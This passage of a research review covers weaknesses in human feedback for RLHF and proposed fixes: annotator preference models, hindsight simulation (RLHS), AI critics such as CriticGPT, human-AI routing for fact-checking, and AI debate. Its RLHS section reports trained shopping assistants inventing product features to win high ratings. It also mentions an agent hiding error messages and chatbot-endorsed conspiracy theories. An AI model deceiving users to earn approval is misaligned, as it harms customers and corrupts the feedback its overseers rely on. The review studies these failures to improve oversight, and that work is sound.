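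The work is theoretical, and the second result requires the system to know β. Both models also assume that people eventually correct their mistakes through experience. That seems reasonable for films, but an annotator who never finds out which answers were wrong cannot learn this way.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

Developers can instead help people give the kind of answer the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring and then compared short stretches of driving.

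People could reasonably make such a comparison in several ways. Most algorithms assume the partial-return rule, in which people prefer the stretch that earned more points. Another possibility is the regret rule, in which they prefer the stretch whose decisions were closer to the best possible. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but buying either was a mistake under the regret rule. A third rule, change in expected return, counts both the points earned and how promising the vehicle's position has become. It matches the regret rule unless the game involves chance.

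The researchers showed some participants the partial return or regret of each stretch, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgments based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgments based on regret. They compared each group with a control group and then trained a reward model on the answers.

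| Intervention | Target rule | Participants (intervention/control) | Did answers fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the numbers | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Shown the numbers | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained, then given a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
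| Trained, then given a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Asked a different question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Asked a different question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Asked a different question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Asked a different question, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

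Showing annotators the numbers works only when developers already know the reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a proof of concept. Training is practical but tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why their answers didn't shift. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In the game that involved chance, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to encourage them to judge paths by change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

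Training people in partial return made their answers match the rule more closely, but the reward learned from those answers did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which can leave the reward undetermined even when people follow it. They judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves rather than with a statistical test, and most groups were small.

All the participants knew the scoring and could see the whole path, so the experiments don't show whether such training would help annotators who lack knowledge or trust a confident tone. The three rules also differ mainly for sequences of decisions, whereas most RLHF for language models compares single replies. Their differences could matter more as annotators judge longer tasks, where a good outcome may come from luck. Even then, changing the algorithm may be easier than training annotators, since in the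 new game untrained participants' answers fitted the regret rule better than trained participants' answers fitted partial return.

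## A shopping assistant rated after the purchase instead of before

Users often rate an assistant before they know how its advice will turn out. A customer who has just chosen a television on a chatbot's advice doesn't yet know whether it has the features the chatbot described. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given before customers saw the outcome, and others on hindsight feedback given afterwards. The assistants trained on the earlier ratings were rated highly but steered customers towards unsuitable products. Customers were better off with the assistants trained on hindsight feedback.

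### The forecast inside a rating

The value of most advice depends on the decisions it leads to. Someone who rates advice immediately, before seeing the result, has to predict how the decision will turn out. Much of the information they use comes from the assistant, so it can raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings often produced what they call positive illusion, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

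In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop had two 8K models, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 whose resolution wasn't listed. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

Unlike the software agent that hid its error messages, this assistant hides nothing about its own actions. The customer has read everything it wrote but is still wrong about what will arrive.

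### Foresight and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world, including facts such as the television's real resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends. EU(s, z) is the customer's expected utility given s and z. It sums the rewards over the next N steps, giving later rewards less weight. It depends on z because what customers believe affects what they buy.

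The foresight value averages this utility over the states that the customer thinks possible:

V_foresight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here b(s | z) is the customer's belief about the world. The hindsight value uses a world model instead, meaning a system that predicts how things will turn out:

V_hindsight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P_W(s)

The customer's state of mind z affects the foresight value through both what the customer does and what they expect to result. An assistant can therefore increase this value by raising the customer's expectations without improving the purchase. z affects the hindsight value only through what the customer does, provided that P_W doesn't depend on the conversation.

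Suppose a shop has one television left, its resolution isn't listed, and 30% of such televisions have 8K. A television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant promises 8K, the customer becomes 90% confident and buys. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Immediate ratings therefore favour the promise, while hindsight ratings favour the admission.

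### From advice to training signal

Collecting ratings after real purchases would be slow, and exposing people to the consequences of bad advice raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has five steps:

1. A customer asks the assistant about the products and receives advice.
2. The customer chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
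3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
4. The customer judges the assistant's service in light of both the conversation and the outcome.
5. A standard training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give advice that earns good judgements.

During training, the customers were simulated too. The language model Llama-3.1-70B held the conversations, made the purchases and gave the feedback. Each time, it visited two shops and picked the one with the better service, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training each assistant and 1,000 for validation. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Liang and colleagues also trained baseline assistants without the third step. They call this version RLHF, although its feedback came from an AI model too.

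Customers could never see a product's features without asking, and in some scenarios they couldn't see prices either. Liang and colleagues also varied how much the customer learned after the purchase. With partial hindsight, the customer received limited information, mostly about the product they had bought, while oracle hindsight gave them all the information.

True utility depends on what the customer needed and what they bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. If they do, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

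This measure penalizes false claims about features heavily but overcharging only lightly. A customer who pays $4,000 for something available for $400 still scores 0.1, which is higher than the score for buying nothing.

### What simulated customers bought

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains it against a reward model.

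| Training | Feedback | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they asked for. These customers gave the assistant almost the highest possible rating. As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose and utility fell, which is the pattern of overoptimisation.

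The damage was significantly worse with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those the reward model overrates, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. When the ratings came after the purchase, the two algorithms did about equally well. Most of the benefit came from telling customers about their own purchase, since full information added only about 0.05.

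*Machine Bullshit*, a later study by the same group, examined what the assistant told customers about the cheapest product. In a third of the scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the product had the requested feature. In another third, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it didn't mention the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
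|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. Afterwards it supported 39%, slightly above the 33% an assistant would get by saying yes to everyone. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that it had stopped reporting what it knew, and that it had mostly not become confused about the products.

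Liang and colleagues repeated the training with assistants that recommend restaurants and others that advise on online courses. They report that hindsight substantially improved alignment there too. As in the shop, the user picks from a list based on what the assistant says and can later check whether the choice met a stated need.

### Two hundred human shoppers

The simulated customers might have been unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through the research site Prolific. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Ten people used each version in each scenario.

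Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with the features hidden. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make their decision. After deciding, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. These choices determined the regret rate.

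| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The gap of 0.05 between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so a company that tested the two assistants on ratings at the end of the conversation, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have found no clear difference between them. The other three differences were highly significant. People who gave the assistant trained with hindsight high immediate ratings also tended to have made good purchases, but immediate ratings of the other assistant did not correlate significantly with purchase quality.

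Participants chose from three fixed actions and read replies that the models had generated in advance, rather than talking freely with the assistants. The study therefore sampled the reactions of 200 participants but the assistants' behaviour in only ten scenarios, though the advantage of hindsight was consistent across them. Participants also spent only about five minutes on the task and shopped for someone else's requirements with imaginary money, so a bad purchase cost them nothing.

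### Truthfulness outside the shop

Training on one narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour on other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested the shopping assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. The assistants trained with hindsight were more accurate than those trained on immediate feedback, for every model and algorithm tested.

TrustLLM, a broader set of tests, gives a sense of scale. The table compares the original Llama-3-8B with the two trained versions.

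| Test | Original | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false statements, average of four tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private information (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Immediate feedback made the model slightly worse on each of these measures, but the changes were so small that it would have been hard to predict its behaviour in the shop from them. Hindsight feedback had a larger but uneven effect. Among the four tests of false statements, the question-answering score rose from 0.41 to 0.52, while the dialogue score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45.

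The privacy result is surprising because nothing in the shopping task involved keeping secrets. Perhaps hindsight training makes a model more cautious in general. That would help on these tests but might annoy a user who wants a direct answer.

### Whether the simulator has to be accurate

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant can mislead a customer but not the world model, and so gains nothing by lying. This requires that the world model never sees what the assistant said, so they suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt included "this television has 8K resolution", a language model used as the world model might well simulate the delivery of an 8K television, and the assistant would then benefit from the lie.

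In a shop, it is easy to keep the assistant's words out of the simulation, because the world model needs only the product the customer picked. This is harder when the assistant's words are part of the action. If someone asks for help with a message to an estranged brother and sends the draft as written, the world model needs the draft to simulate the brother's reaction. A persuasive but bad draft might then mislead the world model as well as the user.

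Even a simulator that never sees the conversation makes errors. As with evaluators, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose the simulator gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the product. A suitable product then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in simulation, and an unsuitable one averages −0.6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, but good advice still scores higher.

Now suppose the simulator is right about most products but wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K. Simulated customers who buy that brand are always satisfied, so training teaches the assistant to recommend it. The simulator has become another proxy, which the assistant can exploit by influencing which product the customer buys, without influencing the simulated facts.

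The headline results in *RLHS* are good evidence for accurate hindsight, but weaker evidence for hindsight from a simulator that has to guess. Every product's features were written down in advance, so the correct verdict could be looked up. The January 2025 version describes giving the simulated customer "ground truth information about the outcome". The later version describes a world model that simulates the outcome, but reports the same figures for the human study.

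### What a customer still can't see

Accurate hindsight can also be incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores 0.81 on the utility measure, so the harm is mild, but the customer would never discover it, because the racks adjust as promised and nothing about the dishwasher shows that a cheaper model had them too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to hide or misstate prices.

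A similar gap affects customers who buy nothing. In the human study, they received no further information, so their second rating was based on the same conversation as their first. That second rating would not correct an assistant that talked a customer out of a good purchase. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues similarly learned to discourage people from travelling.

Customers also have to wait long enough for the consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a judgement after N steps can depart from one that takes in the whole future. If rewards in a single step vary by at most R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen remainder can shift the comparison by at most

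γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when the evaluator sees no future steps, 3.1 when they see ten and about 0.05 when they see fifty. It falls exponentially, but ten steps are far from enough in this example. The proof also assumes that the outcomes shown are correct and that the evaluator follows the standard choice rule. A shopper can spot a missing feature on opening the box, but advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove good or bad.

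Both assistants were also small, and a more capable one might find subtler ways to please a customer who already knows the outcome. The training feedback came from an AI model rather than people. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model agreed with the majority on the better shop in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but they would not be very surprising from a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time.

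### Real outcomes that arrive late

Later research has tried several approaches. The quickest source of hindsight is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes showing the model this message, for example a complaint that the user had asked for only yes or no, and recalculating how likely each word of the original reply would have been. Words that become less likely given the complaint probably contributed to the mistake, so training discourages them. This method needs no ratings, but it catches only problems that the user notices during the conversation. It would have missed the wrong television, because that customer would have replied with thanks.

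*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies longer delays in simulated businesses, where an agent's decisions have effects weeks later. For instance, a customer who receives less than they ordered may cut their orders after the agent has made many other decisions. Working out which decision caused the loss is an old problem in AI, and it would be harder for a personal adviser, since most of what happens to a user in a month has nothing to do with the advice. The agents learn from business results rather than from anyone's judgement.

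Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute did follow real people over time. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 participants, in which people discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Afterwards, 75% reported following its advice. The researchers questioned participants again two to three weeks later and found no improvement in well-being. The trial measured the effect of advice and did not use the answers to train a model, but it shows that developers willing to wait could collect delayed feedback from thousands of people.

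It is less certain whether people would recognise bad advice by then. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, such exchanges received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

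Sharma and colleagues also found two groups of about 50 cases each in which users had apparently acted on what Claude told them. In one group, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote that the message "wasn't me". If these users had given ratings in hindsight, those would probably have corrected their immediate ones.

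The other group had come to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the stories. Some may have changed their minds later, since the analysis could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. But a user who still believes in an imagined plot would give the advice a good rating in hindsight, even after losing a friend over it.

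## AI critics and fact-checking aids for human raters

Hindsight can't correct an error that the evaluator never discovers. Developers can instead give the evaluator an AI critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique listing possible faults in the answer. The evaluator checks each possible fault before rating the answer, and developers train the next model on these better-informed ratings.

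This approach assumes that checking a critique is easier than checking the answer. A rater who would never have noticed that a program fails on empty files can test for this in a minute after reading about it in a critique. In Xing's formula, a correct critique raises β, the attention to a real difference, while a convincing but false one shifts η, the bias.

### OpenAI's first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model both to summarise passages and to criticise summaries. They asked annotators to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find, without a time limit. Annotators who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws.

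Some of those extra flaws could have been false alarms that annotators accepted too readily. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% without, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be valid as the rest. Annotators with help also rated the model's own summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without.

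In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's programs. Judging a critique is difficult when nobody knows which bugs a program contains, so annotators first inserted subtle bugs and described them. The annotators then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT's reward model.

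CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, annotators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and made trivial complaints, both more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, they covered more of the serious problems than reviewers working alone, but no more than CriticGPT by itself. They helped mainly by removing bad complaints, so the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's, though still more than those that people wrote unaided.

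McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another annotator reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators lowered the rating as much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the results confirm that faulty answers had entered the training data with perfect ratings.

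Neither team trained a new model on the improved ratings, so neither tested whether those ratings produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make training worse.

### Sending each item to the better judge

If an AI checks answers more accurately than a typical annotator, developers might use the AI alone. But a person can still help if the two make different mistakes. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when the two together do better than either alone.

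One way to combine AI and human judgments is routing, which sends each item to whichever judge is more likely to be right. Suppose an AI and a person each check the same 100 answers. On the 80 answers where the AI is confident, it judges 72 correctly and the person judges 60 correctly. On the 20 where the AI is unsure, it judges 10 correctly and the person judges 14 correctly. The AI alone gets 82 right and the person alone gets 74. If the AI judges the first 80 and the person judges the other 20, they get 72 + 14 = 86 right.

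Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the accuracy of such a combination as

P(AI right) + P(sent to person, person right, AI wrong) − P(sent to person, person wrong, AI right)

Routing therefore improves the score only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce. In the example, the person corrects 7 errors and introduces 3, which raises the score from 82 to 86.

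Help from the AI can change both numbers. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. The table shows how different kinds of help might affect the 20 uncertain answers, half of which the AI judges correctly.

| How the person judges the 20 uncertain answers | Correct where the AI is right (of 10) | Correct where the AI is wrong (of 10) | Combined score (of 100) |
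|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 7 | 7 | 86 |
| Sees the AI's evidence | 8 | 7 | 87 |
| Sees the AI's verdict and often follows it | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Always copies the AI's verdict | 10 | 0 | 82 |

A person who copied the AI on all 100 answers would score 82 instead of 74. A developer who measured only the person's accuracy would think the aid was a success, even though the person and the AI together would do no better than the AI alone.

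### Fact-checking Gemini's sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing and AI help together at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers, with three voting on each sentence.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. They also recruited people without special training in fact-checking, who could do their own research online.

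The AI was more accurate overall, but people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

| Judge | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with aided people judging the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

To find the best form of help, Jain and colleagues compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. One of the nine saw both an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. The next table gives the average accuracy of individuals, which is lower than that of majorities.

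| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

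The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor repeatedly warning people that its output could be misleading prevented this. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People drew their own conclusions from these, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

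The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the benefit of the quotations, because the higher figure comes from a later round open to people who had already practised the task. When the researchers tested the more experienced group again, routing to unaided people reached 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the results on, so the gain from routing might be smaller on new sentences.

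### Less success on other tasks

This success was hard to repeat in two follow-up studies that covered a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) paired people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The possible gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

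Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues used tasks closer to the supervision of AI systems. Their 3,957 questions included whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Groups of three unaided people answered 62.5% correctly by vote, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so picking whichever was right on each question would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

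The study tested two forms of help for raters. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Google's Gemini 3 Flash split questions into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Form of help | People's overall accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
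| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Gemini's help made people slightly more accurate overall, but they corrected about 40% fewer of its errors. For unsafe, detailed robot plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

Offering several answers did not make people choose more critically. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about users' preferences.

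In one case, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to judge which of two replies the user preferred. All three unaided raters chose correctly. Sonnet's explanation criticised the preferred reply for mentioning a film "without prior context", and all three raters who saw the explanation chose the other reply. The study had left out the earlier conversation, which may have explained the film reference.

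Routing achieved little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of judges. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better judge alone. Across all the test questions, the best pairing, Sonnet with unaided people, raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, while perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

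The main difficulty was that the models' confidence did not reliably predict their errors. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. One routing rule kept those verdicts and so missed 39 correct human judgements. Jain and colleagues had a checker whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. Without such a checker, routing can do more harm than good.

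The follow-up doesn't refute the earlier finding about quotations, because Shi and colleagues didn't test aids that showed only evidence. Their aids also couldn't search the web, which may be why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. They can't show that they assigned people to the aids at random, so some of the differences may reflect who used each aid. Still, Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues also found that people benefited much more from seeing an AI's answers when those answers were right.

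### Aids that share the system's errors

An aid may share the errors of the system it checks. If both learned the same false claim from similar training data, the aid will not report it, and the annotator may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues used a single model to write and criticise summaries so that any information the writer had about its mistakes would also be available to the critic. But such a critic also has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer.

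Saunders and colleagues reply that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. They found that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This argument is strong for slips, such as a detail the model left out and can find by rereading the passage. It is weaker for false beliefs, because rereading an answer doesn't reveal that a belief behind it is false. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink in larger models.

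Using a critic from another developer helps only partly, because different developers' models still make many of the same errors. Shi and colleagues measured how far two judges' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people and either model scored about 0.41. Choosing the correct judge whenever either was right would have given 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 78.1–79.1% with people and one of the models. A person can therefore be a more useful partner than a second AI without being more accurate. But this advantage depends on people judging unaided, and the aids in the study made their errors more like the AI's.

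Jain and colleagues limited the aid's ability to mislead by having software check that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. This prevented the AI from inventing sources, but it could still overlook an important one or quote an unreliable page.

Routing by confidence leaves another gap, because the AI's confident mistakes never reach a person. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, which is about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best combination. Better help for human raters on the other 280 sentences could not have removed any of these errors.

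Shi and colleagues propose testing future aids specifically on confidently wrong answers. They also suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's advice, which earlier research found can reduce over-reliance. Developers would then have a record of the person's independent judgement, even if the advice later changed their mind.

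## Debates between AI systems before a less expert judge

An AI critic can be wrong too, and a rater who missed a fault in an answer may not be able to tell whether the critic has found one. A second system could criticise the critique, and the first could reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed continuing this exchange until the two systems disagree about something simple enough for a person to judge.

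### How a debate works

The protocol has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and decides which one gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

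After training, the systems can answer questions without a debate. People don't need to judge every training debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge might pick Bali after the opening answers, Alaska after Alice's objection and Bali again after Bob's reply. The debate should therefore end only when neither side can change the judge's mind with another statement.

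A debate that follows a single line of argument leaves many points undiscussed, but it can still settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge checks.

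A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can handle the problems in the complexity class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that when two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle the problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

### What has to hold for honesty to win

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar loses to an honest opponent of equal ability, and training should push both systems towards honesty.

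The honest debater must be able to find the flaw in its opponent's argument, and the original theory of debate allowed it an unrealistic amount of computation to do so. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many.

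A judge can identify the truth more reliably when a lying debater has to commit to its claim in advance. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits that two programs could see and the judge couldn't. The programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen by an honest program and a lying one, accuracy was 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it could change its claim during the debate. Neither program could lie about a pixel, and debates in words need a similar safeguard, such as quotations that software has checked.

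Finally, the judge must decide the last point correctly and accept that it settles the debate. Irving and colleagues worried that people would reject sound arguments against something they already believed. Persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues give some reason for concern, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Stories the judge could not read

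Early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of long passages and questions that Wen and colleagues also used for their reading task. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, found that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

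Longer debates produced better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most of the debaters had experience in competitive debate. They could read the story and show short quotations from it to the judge, who couldn't read it but could ask questions and choose when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models.

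| Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| AI (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

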